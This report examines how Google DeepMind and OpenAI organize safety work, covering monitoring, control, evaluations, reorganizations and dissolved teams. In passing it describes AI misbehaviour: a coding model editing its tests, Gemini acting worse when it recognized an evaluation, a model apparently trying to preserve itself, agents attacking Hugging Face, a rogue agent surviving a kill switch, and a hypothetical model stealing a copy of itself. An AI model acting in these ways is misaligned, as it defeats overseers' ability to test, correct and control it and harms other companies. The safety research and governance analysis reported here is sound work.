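Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that the team had found the plan very useful for organizing its work. This is unusually direct evidence that a written theory of alignment influenced how a company divided its staff, although it comes from two people who helped write the theory. The table roughly matches the plan's main parts to the subteams and areas of work in the 2024 and 2026 accounts.

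| Part of the 2025 plan | 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Frontier Safety | Frontier Safety, with many other Google teams |
| Amplified oversight | Amplified Oversight | Amplified Oversight |
| Robust training | Recognized as a need | Deep Alignment, in part |
| Monitoring and control | Recognized as a need | Agent Control and Monitorability |
| Interpretability | Mechanistic Interpretability | Language Model Interpretability |
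| Testing whether a model is aligned | No area of its own | Alignment Evaluations |

The two parts of the plan that the team had only identified as needs in 2024 had people working on them by 2026. In early 2025 the team still described itself under the headings AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety, but expected its biggest change of direction to be toward monitoring. Causal Alignment, a more theoretical line of research on what agents believe and want, appears in both accounts but doesn't match any single part of the plan.

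Agent Control and Monitorability mostly studies the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Many researchers had doubted that this text was worth monitoring, because it often doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Shah and Farquhar reply that this happens mostly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need to write anything down. On a task that requires long reasoning, such as planning a theft without getting caught, the model has to use the text to succeed, so the text must contain relevant information. The team reports experimental support for this. It also devised a measure of how much sequential reasoning a model's design lets it do without writing any of it out, because the argument gets weaker as that amount grows.

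The team expects to rely more on AI control if future models stop reasoning in readable text. It has already worked with Google's security staff to build monitors into AI agents that work inside the company.

The research on amplified oversight has gone less well. In 2024, Shah and colleagues reported tests of debate using models that hadn't been trained for it. When the debaters could see information that the judge couldn't, theory suggested that debate should be nearly as good as showing the judge everything, but it did significantly worse. When the debaters and judge had the same information, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. The researchers attributed the results to the judges, since the debaters' arguments seemed quite good, and planned to train both. Two years later, most of the subteam was working on debate experiments but had not yet published them. The plan's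 first step therefore still depends on a method with little public evidence that it works.

Another method from the same subteam applies more directly to reward hacking. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward an early action for a high score many steps later, so a model may learn to tamper with something now to score well afterwards. DeepMind's alternative, MONA, rewards each action according to whether an overseer approves of it when it happens, based partly on where the overseer expects it to lead. A model trained this way has no incentive to learn a cheat that takes several steps, even one the overseer would never have noticed. It also can't learn a good long-term plan unless the overseer understands why the steps are useful.

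Shah and Farquhar say that alignment evaluation projects are usually either important or feasible, but not both. A test that a deceptive model couldn't fool would be extremely valuable, but they think nobody is close to building one. Their researchers have instead put models in realistic situations, taken from actual use, where a model with bad aims could commit sabotage. They doubt this would catch a very competent schemer but hope it would catch an early one. In another test, Gemini behaved worse when it recognized that it was being evaluated, apparently because it treated the evaluation as a test of strategic skill.

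### Deep Alignment and work on current models

The largest policy change is Deep Alignment, which works with the Gemini teams to get better alignment methods into current models. The AGI safety team had previously avoided this work because it preferred more conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligence. It also thought that working on Gemini's day-to-day priorities took a lot of effort and gave researchers little insight into future risks.

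Shah and Farquhar give several reasons for the reversal. They now think current models are probably similar to the future systems that will substantially speed up AI research, so a method that aligns current models has a good chance of working on those systems too. Early choices may also be hard to undo. For example, models reason in readable text today partly because they learned from human writing, and a developer who trains this away might not get it back. Finally, AI might advance so quickly that one of the next few Gemini models does AI research itself, so that model would be the one to align.

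The subteam has studied how different stages of post-training affect Gemini's safety, and why simple filters on the example answers used in training fail to give a model the properties researchers want. It has also trained models on artificial documents meant to give them good principles, similar to what Anthropic did in *Teaching Claude Why*.

The old worry still partly stands, because work on a commercial model takes effort and product deadlines will affect which experiments researchers can run. The main change is in the forecast of how soon ordinary-looking models will matter. That forecast seems reasonable, but the team has identified a weak point in it. If developers switch to models that no longer reason in text, some of what researchers learn from today's Gemini may not carry over.

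### Interpretability after sparse autoencoders

In 2024, the interpretability subteam concentrated on sparse autoencoders, the feature-finding networks that Anthropic also used. Researchers hoped people could recognize what each feature represented. The subteam designed two improved versions of these networks and released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's smaller Gemma 2 models.

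It then tried to use them for practical tasks and got mostly negative results, so it moved most of its effort elsewhere. In the new approach, which Shah and Farquhar call pragmatic, researchers pick an important problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and use whatever method works best.

This approach has produced probes, which are small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of something specific, such as an attempt at misuse. Google now uses them in its products. The approach has also produced model forensics, which investigates why a model did something suspicious. In one case, a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, and the researchers traced the behavior to ambiguous instructions, which moved the case from what the plan calls misalignment towards what it calls mistakes.

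Anthropic's blind audit, in which sparse autoencoders helped researchers find a model's hidden aim, doesn't necessarily conflict with DeepMind's results. Researchers have to decide in advance what a probe should detect, and the auditors didn't know what they were looking for. DeepMind still works with sparse autoencoders and included them in Gemma Scope 2, but the two companies have reached different conclusions about how much of a safety program to build on them.

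### Frontier safety across Google

The AGI safety team did much of the work on Google's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024. By July 2026, according to Shah and Farquhar, the work involved "a huge number of teams across Google." For example, partner teams had developed the evaluations for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, while the AGI safety team contributed tests of whether a model could act stealthily or understand its own situation.

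The framework's second version added a section on misalignment, which the team says no other company's framework had at the time, and its third added harmful manipulation. Google uses its models in many products, while a smaller developer might have one chatbot and one service for programmers. Putting probes into production meant changing many parts of Google's systems, and Shah and Farquhar credit the framework with getting that work started well before anyone needed it.

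This weakens the idea that one technical group can be responsible for severe risk. The group can write the framework and run some of the tests, but it needs other teams to build and operate most of the protections.

### The councils

DeepMind also has two councils that bring technical and responsibility staff together. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, the Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates the company's research, projects and collaborations. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair it. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, has led the AGI Safety Council, which advises on extreme risks from more powerful future systems.

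The 2025 framework gave such councils a more specific job. If an evaluation suggested that a model was approaching a dangerous level of capability, one or more of Google's governance bodies, which could include either council, had to approve the response plan. This gave them real power, but not necessarily the power to stop a launch that senior executives want.

### The 2026 reorganization

On August 5, 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Fortune (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over daily operations and now reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic.

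Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, to the global affairs organization, which handles lobbying and public policy. Journal reporter Erin Woo had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Google planned the move for early September.

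This was not the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, though some headlines called it the AI safety team. It tested Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studied chatbots' psychological effects on users. The risk testing overlaps with the misuse half of the 2025 plan, so Google was moving part of its work on severe risk along with its work on other harms.

Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* gives the fullest account of the staff's objections. Staff feared that the move would make their research less independent and their tests less likely to detect threats. They also expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work, which would make it harder to know what to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

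Google denied that its safety programs would suffer. It said that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on its models and products. This argument has some merit, since a central team can serve every Google product. But in 2024 the company had moved responsible-AI staff in the other direction because it wanted them close to where it built its models, and it didn't explain in its 2026 statement why that reason no longer applied.

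The move could strengthen or weaken the independence that staff worry about. Leaving DeepMind could make the testers freer to criticize its models, because their managers would no longer be responsible for building them. But their new managers have to defend Google to governments, and may not welcome a report that a model helps people make weapons. DeepMind had already combined some of these functions. Stanford's undated profile *Tom Lue* describes one DeepMind vice president as overseeing its legal, public policy and frontier safety and governance teams.

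Much depends on whether the testers still get unreleased models early enough to find problems and whether anyone has to act on their findings. Staff may not be able to tell outsiders how this has gone. In November, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that DeepMind employees in London were increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on what they could say.

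## Placing safety work inside model development

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive responsible for both research and safety. A month later, news came that Google would do the opposite and move its responsibility team out of DeepMind. The reasoning for OpenAI's approach is that a model's safety depends mostly on how its developers train it, so safety staff should work alongside the people who choose the data, rewards and training methods. Kohli expressed much the same view by comparing AI safety to bridge design, and Google DeepMind has acted on part of it by having its Deep Alignment subteam work with the Gemini developers.

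### Why safety staff might sit with developers

By the time a model is ready to launch, its developers have made most of the decisions that shape its behavior. In the case of the coding model that edits its tests, a safety researcher who reviews the coding exercises before training can ask for locked test files, which might take an afternoon. An evaluator who discovers the behavior two weeks before launch has to ask the company to repeat part of an expensive training run, and may have to settle for a monitor that flags the edits.

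Researchers who work with the training team can also see how a model's habit developed. Developers typically save copies of the model during training, along with its scores and samples of its attempts. If scores on coding exercises jump, a researcher can read the attempts from that day to find out whether the model got better at programming or learned to cheat. Someone who receives only the finished model has to guess what to look for.

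Faster releases make early involvement more valuable. If a safety review takes three weeks, it takes up about 12% of the cycle at a company that releases a model every six months, but half the cycle at one that releases a model every six weeks. The second company has to shorten the review or run it during training, which requires reviewers who follow the training closely.

Another argument for placing safety work inside model development is that warnings are more likely to be acted on. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that a central risk team may file warnings without acting on them, and that the staff who write its assessments are not the ones closest to the models. Many security organizations have moved risk analysis next to engineering for these reasons. A researcher who sits with developers can take a problem straight to the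 person who will fix it.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how quickly this can work at OpenAI. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw it fail in ways existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations and improve the model's alignment on long tasks. It also began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control, then restored limited access. This is good evidence for fast feedback between the people who find problems and the people who fix them, but weaker evidence for any particular reporting line, since two separate teams that work well together could do the same.

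### OpenAI's July 2026 merger

Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, described the older structure during the legal battle between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Besides Safety Systems and Preparedness, it included an alignment team that helped train models to fit human values, a model policy team that wrote the Model Spec (OpenAI's document on how its models should behave), and other teams that ran investigations. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* gives the total headcount in its title.

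In July, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. Wired's Maxwell Zeff saw a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already a vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under her.

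Chen gave two reasons. He wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models much more often and releasing them after shorter cycles, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." He told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions."

Of these reasons for the merger, influence on training is the one that specifically favors putting safety under research, because it depends on the manager's position in the company. Coordination gets easier when teams share a manager, whether that manager comes from research or from safety. According to CTech, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later defended the company's restructuring in similar terms, as closer integration of research, safety, security and model development.

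The merger may have changed less than it seemed to. According to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which relays a report by The Information, safety was reporting to Chen by the spring and security was under Brockman. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes Heidecke's job as already combining model alignment, reward design, and evaluations for dangerous capabilities. If The Information was right, the merger's main effect was to settle disagreements one level lower. Glaese could now settle a dispute between safety systems and alignment research that once went to Chen.

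Several safety leaders left around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, the ethics head Chloé Bakalar, the chief futurist Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. It also cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganization. OpenAI was also preparing to go public. With so much changing at once, nobody can attribute what OpenAI did next to the merger alone.

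### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's areas to senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) uses the company's description of the change, "streamlining", in its headline.

OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in a statement to The Next Web and ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, "our head of safety."

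In both accounts, the work continues, with different senior people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The Next Web, which added the denial to its article on August 18, noted that this arrangement was not in dispute and that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. The two sides disagree about whether the people doing the work still make up a team.

What happened to the team's head doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness. When the merger became public in July, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness. The Next Web reported in August that Scandinaro was staying to work on the implications of self-improving AI. Since self-improvement is one of the three areas in OpenAI's statement, he may now lead part of what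 he used to run. The spokesperson didn't mention anyone between the three leaders and Jain.

Even if the same people do the same work, it matters whether they form a team if some dangers fall between their areas. Suppose a model is fairly good at breaking into computer systems and at AI research, but below OpenAI's threshold for both. Together, those abilities might let it steal a copy of itself and improve the copy. The cyber leader and the self-improvement leader could each correctly report that the model is below the threshold. Someone has to be responsible for considering the two results together, and for the "unknown unknowns" that OpenAI originally asked Preparedness to look for.

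Jain could do this, since all three leaders report to her. But she is also responsible for more routine safety work, and if no one below her oversees all the catastrophic risks, she has to divide her attention between those risks and day-to-day problems with ChatGPT. If OpenAI has kept a head of preparedness, or some equivalent, this worry mostly disappears.

A central team didn't guarantee that anyone had all the relevant information, either. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that one of its teams had seen warning signs in late May, well before its models attacked Hugging Face in July, but that the warnings did not reach the leaders responsible. Preparedness still existed in May and the merger had not yet happened, so the best-documented failure to pass on a warning occurred under the structure that critics of the changes would prefer.

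### Who settles a disagreement

Critics of the merger worry most about what happens when safety staff want to delay something. Some, cited by The Next Web, argue that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, from the newsletter aidatumpoint, points out that Glaese reports to Chen. If Jain wants to hold back a launch and Glaese or Chen disagrees, the question might never reach anyone outside the research organization. A safety chief who reported directly to Altman could put the case to him as the research chief's equal.

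A research chief usually gets credit for capable models that arrive on time. When an evaluation gives an ambiguous result, someone has to decide whether it justifies a month's delay. Even a careful person who has spent a year working towards the launch has reasons to read the result generously.

Embedded researchers might also come to share their colleagues' assumptions. If everyone on a team is used to a model that occasionally tampers with its tests, a newcomer who objects may learn to treat the tampering as a known quirk. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan recommended a separate red team for much the same reason.

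OpenAI has some checks outside the research organization. In 2025, it brought all its safety governance together under the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that Agarwal then chaired, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The board has its own Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, and OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release. These bodies weaken the objection, but they can act only on problems that staff report to them, and under the merged structure the people who know about test results mostly work for the research organization.

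The arguments for integration are strongest for daily work and weakest for launch decisions. A researcher needs to be close to a training run to influence it, but doesn't need to share a boss with the people running it. The teams that succeeded in Anthropic's blind audit needed access, but they didn't need to report to a particular manager.

Chen could reply that access depends on the reporting line. A busy training team answers its own colleagues first and may treat requests from another department as interruptions. Conway's argument supports him to some extent. But a company can give reviewers in another department the right to see training data by a set deadline. It is much harder to make people independent of the manager who decides their promotions.

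### What a reporting line can't fix

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

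Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers plan for failure and build in redundancy so that no single fault or human error leads to disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes his claim that OpenAI and other laboratories work with far less redundancy, although an irreversible loss of control would do more harm than any single meltdown. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

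An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down."

OpenAI and Robinson draw opposite lessons from similar events. OpenAI wrote that its experience with the long-running model had reinforced the value of iterative deployment, because limited use revealed failures that its tests had missed. Robinson sees the same practice as trial and error. Who is right about a given release depends on whether the company can undo a mistake. OpenAI can cut off access and try again if a model misbehaves while a few employees are using it, but it can't undo the mistake once agents have broken into another company's systems.

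Robinson wrote about culture, but his call for redundancy also applies to team structure. If the same managers run two safety checks under the same launch deadline, pressure to ship could weaken both, which is a reason to keep at least one check outside the development organization. His proposal to bring in experts from other industries would work whether safety teams sit inside or outside that organization.

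Reorganizing teams would not give those experts more time. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next," and safety staff who join the development teams would have to sprint with them. He also thought he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but found this next to impossible because the company was moving so fast. His experience is some evidence against the hope that people gain influence just by being close to the work.

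A team structure also depends on people being willing to report bad news. In October 2026, the week after OpenAI fired them, safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent its oversight bodies an open letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts, and called the freedom to do so "itself an essential safety mechanism." They denied leaking information and said they had followed the company's norms at the time. The letter gives one side of an employment dispute and can't establish how afraid their colleagues were.

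Still, the problem identified in the letter gets worse as safety work moves closer to development. Tomek Korbak had helped investigate why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder for people to monitor, the kind of question that only someone with access to development can answer. Researchers in such jobs learn about problems first, and reporting them might embarrass the colleagues and managers they work with every day.

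Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to write clear rules for how employees may work with other safety organizations. An embedded auditor would have the access that integration is supposed to provide, but their career wouldn't depend on an OpenAI manager. OpenAI would still decide what the auditor could see.

### Meta and xAI

Meta moved safety staff into product development well before OpenAI's merger. In November 2023, it broke up its Responsible AI team, sending most members to the group that built generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. The company said they would continue to support responsible AI work across Meta. The team had worked on subjects including fairness to different groups of users, so its breakup is weak evidence about research on advanced AI. Meta's first frontier safety framework, published in February 2025,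 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no category for misalignment.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set out to assign individual risks to individual people. In its 2025 risk management framework, it planned to name "risk owners" for areas such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. This resembles OpenAI's description of its three research leaders. Naming a person at least makes clear who should answer for a failure. But a risk owner with no staff, no computing power and no say over launches can be blamed for a problem without being able to do much about it.

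As these two companies illustrate, outsiders have trouble telling integrated safety work apart from neglect. A company that says safety is part of everyone's job may have hundreds of engineers who spend a good part of their time on it, or hardly any. Journalists and former employees notice when a separate team shrinks or disappears, but there may be nothing to report when engineers on a training team gradually spend less time on safety.

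### What would show that integration works

The most direct evidence would be training decisions that changed because safety researchers objected. OpenAI made some large changes within weeks of the merger. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the critical level for cybersecurity had added urgency to its work on safeguards across all stages of training. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that OpenAI had slowed some frontier training and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards.

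The pause shows that research leaders can hold back their own training runs, which the critics' argument gives reason to doubt. But it is a weak test of the merger, because OpenAI had just had to explain publicly how its models attacked another company, and almost any team structure would probably have led to some kind of pause. The Next Web also noted that OpenAI had not said who made the decision. It would be much better evidence if a safety researcher inside the team prompted a costly change to a training run before any incident.

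Monitoring may soon provide such a test. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the reasoning of frontier models was becoming harder to monitor, and urged companies not to pursue developments that would make this worse. OpenAI's researchers might find a design that makes a model more capable but leaves its reasoning unreadable. If safety staff in the research organization have the influence Chen described, they should sometimes be able to get that design rejected, even when a competitor might use it.

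Delayed launches are harder to interpret. Successful integration could reduce last-minute delays, because developers would already have fixed the problems that used to cause them. But delays would also fall if safety staff stopped objecting. To tell these apart, outsiders would also need to know what went wrong after each release. A drop in delays would favor integration if serious failures also fell, but would suggest that the critics were right about lost leverage if failures rose.

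Companies could also measure how early they find problems. Brockman wrote that OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*, and the long-running model's failures emerged only once employees were using it. For every serious problem, a company could record when in development someone first noticed it and how long it took to reach someone who could change the training or stop the model. In the Hugging Face case, the attack came more than a month after the first warning signs, and word of them still had not reached the right people. If integration works as Chen hopes, that delay should shrink to days, and OpenAI could publish the figure without revealing anything about how it builds its models.

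## What happened to the work of dissolved teams

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI broke up three teams that worked largely on problems a company can put off. Superalignment studied how to supervise superintelligence, AGI Readiness advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more capable AI, and Mission Alignment promoted OpenAI's stated purpose. People who favor separate teams expect such work to fade without one, while those who favor integration expect the colleagues who build the models to continue it. Much of the technical research at OpenAI continued in a form closer to current products. The policy work went to several teams, and the company took more than a year and a half to create another team with a similar brief.

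### Superalignment, May 2024

OpenAI ended its Superalignment team within days of losing the team's two leaders. Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May, and Leike announced his that Friday. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them, according to Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that they joined the broader research organization, and that OpenAI presented this as better than keeping them apart from other researchers.

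Google and Meta had also dispersed their safety staff. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the companies argued that safety work should happen throughout a company rather than in a silo. Critics thought a dedicated team was the best way to get enough resources for the work and give safety staff a say in decisions.

Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had spent months "sailing against the wind," sometimes without enough computing power. But he also told his former colleagues that they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed (Goldman, 2024).

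In reply, Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model." They wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities." Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on how to make later models safe. So OpenAI was changing its research strategy around the time it ended the Superalignment team, and the team might have had to change direction even if OpenAI had kept it.

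John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had worked on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", led the company's alignment work after Leike. He left for Anthropic about three months later. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* lists his departure among several others.

Many of the researchers also left. By August, they included Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu and Steven Bills (Fortune, 2024). Burns, Kirchner and Wu had worked on the weak-to-strong paper. Counting Leike and Sutskever, at least five of the twelve people who wrote it left within nine months of its publication. Bills had led OpenAI's best-known work on automated interpretability, a 2023 project in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of what individual neurons did in the much smaller GPT-2.

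Leike had joined Anthropic by the end of May 2024. He said he would continue the superalignment mission there, with a team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. These topics had been a large part of his agenda at OpenAI.

### The promised computing power

Kahn's article gives the most detailed account of what happened to OpenAI's pledge to give its Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never came close to that share. The team received a much smaller amount through the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Teams could request extra compute between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned Superalignment down. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief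 technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

His sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever remained an employee but no longer helped direct the team, so it lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

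Either explanation for the shortage weakens the case that a separate team protects long-term work. If the shortage mostly followed the fight over Altman, the team was only as secure as its leader's standing with the chief executive. If it started earlier, even a co-founder backed by a public promise couldn't get the team what it needed.

It's harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. One source told Kahn that the team never learned how the 20% was to be calculated. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for the first three years with most of the commitment in the fourth. Tech Brew relays a later New Yorker report that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. This is far below 5% a year, but it matches the third interpretation. Under that interpretation, OpenAI could have claimed to be on schedule if it hadn't dissolved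 the team in the first year.

The percentages might also have different bases. The New Yorker's figure may be a share of the compute OpenAI had later. If OpenAI's compute had doubled since the pledge, 2% of the new total would be 4% of the old one.

Kahn's sources were all anonymous. They feared for their jobs or for equity they had already earned, because OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements that let it take back equity from anyone who criticized the company. Altman said he had been unaware of the clause and that the company had never enforced it. Some of the sources may have resented the managers who refused their requests, and the New Yorker may have spoken to some of the same people. But Leike complained publicly about the shortage, and OpenAI gave Kahn no competing figure. The team probably got far less than most readers of the 2023 announcement would have expected.

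According to one source, the shortage had already blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. So the work that OpenAI dispersed in May 2024 was well short of the program it had announced, and some of the work people regretted losing had never started.

### AGI Readiness, October 2024

AGI Readiness ended when Brundage left. Fortune (2024) reported that he left partly because of limits on what he could publish, and that he wanted to continue his work with fewer constraints. Futurism's *The world is also not ready* quotes him on his decision to influence AI "from outside the industry rather than inside."

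Most coverage led with Brundage's statement that neither OpenAI nor the world was ready for AGI. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and he said it was a separate question whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time. But he thought the remaining gaps were large enough that he would work on AI policy for the rest of his career. His statement was much milder than Leike's, and he didn't present it as an accusation.

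Pamela Mishkin's economics researchers, until recently a subteam of AGI Readiness, moved together. ITPro reported that they would work under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. OpenAI split the rest of AGI Readiness among other teams. Brundage wrote that he was arranging to transfer some projects to Achiam's Mission Alignment team, then a month old.

This didn't work for at least one person, a policy researcher who had studied dangerous-capability evaluations, digital sentience and the governance of AI agents. The researcher left soon afterwards, telling colleagues that after the team's dissolution they couldn't see a place at OpenAI to continue that kind of work. This is better evidence than a departure alone, because the researcher gave the lack of a place as a reason for leaving while praising the company for having supported such work. A new executive wanted the economic research,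 but questions about digital sentience may not have clearly fit into any other team's work.

OpenAI eventually created a similar team, Strategic Futures. In Foundation for American Innovation's *That Untravell'd World* (2026), its incoming head said the team would start in July 2026 and report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. It would cover catastrophic risk, AI systems that improve themselves, effects on jobs, and relations between AI companies and governments. Its brief overlapped heavily with that of AGI Readiness because it included both proposals for legislation and governance inside OpenAI.

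The 20 months in between suggest that the work was still needed after the team was dissolved. Others may have done some of it, since OpenAI had policy and global affairs staff throughout. But AGI Readiness was responsible for asking whether OpenAI itself was prepared, and people spread among other teams had other duties.

Brundage continued part of the agenda outside OpenAI. Lawfare's *Miles Brundage* lists him as founding executive director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). He can now publish without asking OpenAI, but an outside institute can see only the internal procedures a company chooses to show it.

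### Mission Alignment, February 2026

News reports disagree about the purpose of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the story, described a seven-person team that OpenAI created to promote its mission. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'*, wrote that OpenAI had formed the team to keep its models safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, and The Next Web called it "Superalignment's successor." If these last two accounts are right, OpenAI had dissolved its main team for aligning future systems twice in two years.

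OpenAI's own statements support Platformer, because the work they describe for Achiam doesn't resemble research on supervising a superintelligence. In the September 2024 note that created his role, quoted by Telangana Today, Altman asked him to work across the company "to ensure that we get all pieces (and culture) right" for the mission. Achiam would report directly to Altman. A year later, OpenAI (2025) described his job as helping with "defining and evangelizing the mission." At the event where OpenAI used that description, he talked about meetings with nonprofits and philanthropies, and the host credited his team with much of OpenAI's work with outside experts.

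Panda's description seems to belong to a different team. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* (2024), a job advertisement posted a month before Mission Alignment existed, describes the Alignment team's purpose as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values." Somebody probably confused two teams with similar names. Such errors are easy to pass on. For example, an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) states as fact that Preparedness ended, although this is disputed.

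Superalignment's real successor was on the research side. By November 2024, OpenAI was recruiting for the role of *Researcher, Alignment Science*, to make AI systems follow human intent even as their capabilities "scale beyond human ability to directly supervise them." This is almost exactly the problem Superalignment started with.

OpenAI called the end of Mission Alignment a "routine reorganisation," according to Panda, and did not say where the team's staff went. Achiam became chief futurist and wrote in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* that he would study how the world will change in response to AI. He named one colleague, the physicist Jason Pruet. The two of them and others at OpenAI argued in a paper on international security that uncertainty about AI's effects is itself a source of strategic risk. This work is closer to what AGI Readiness did than to promoting a mission inside the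 company.

The new arrangement lasted less than six months. Achiam announced in July that he was leaving. He gave no particular reason and said that people can also work toward safe AGI outside a frontier laboratory. OpenAI had not named a replacement at the time, according to 莊's Chinese-language report *OpenAI再失一名元老*.

Little formal authority disappeared with the Mission Alignment team. Achiam explained in 2025 that the board's Safety and Security Committee had the final say on releases and safety standards, and that its members could consider only the mission when deciding. Kwon added that this followed from their legal duties as directors of a nonprofit. The committee still exists, but it works at board level. A team working across the company might have noticed a conflict with the mission much earlier, although there is no public example of Mission Alignment doing so.

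### Where each problem went

The table shows what happened to work on five problems during these changes. It uses only public evidence, so "unclear" means that OpenAI may have continued the work without saying so.

| Problem | Owner before | Owner after | Published since | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Superalignment | Alignment Science and Alignment Oversight at OpenAI; Leike's team at Anthropic | Research on AI critics, monitoring and model confessions | Continued, with more attention to current models |
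| Weak-to-strong generalization | Superalignment | Leike's team at Anthropic; no named owner at OpenAI | Anthropic's 2026 experiment with automated researchers | Moved, at least in part; unclear at OpenAI |
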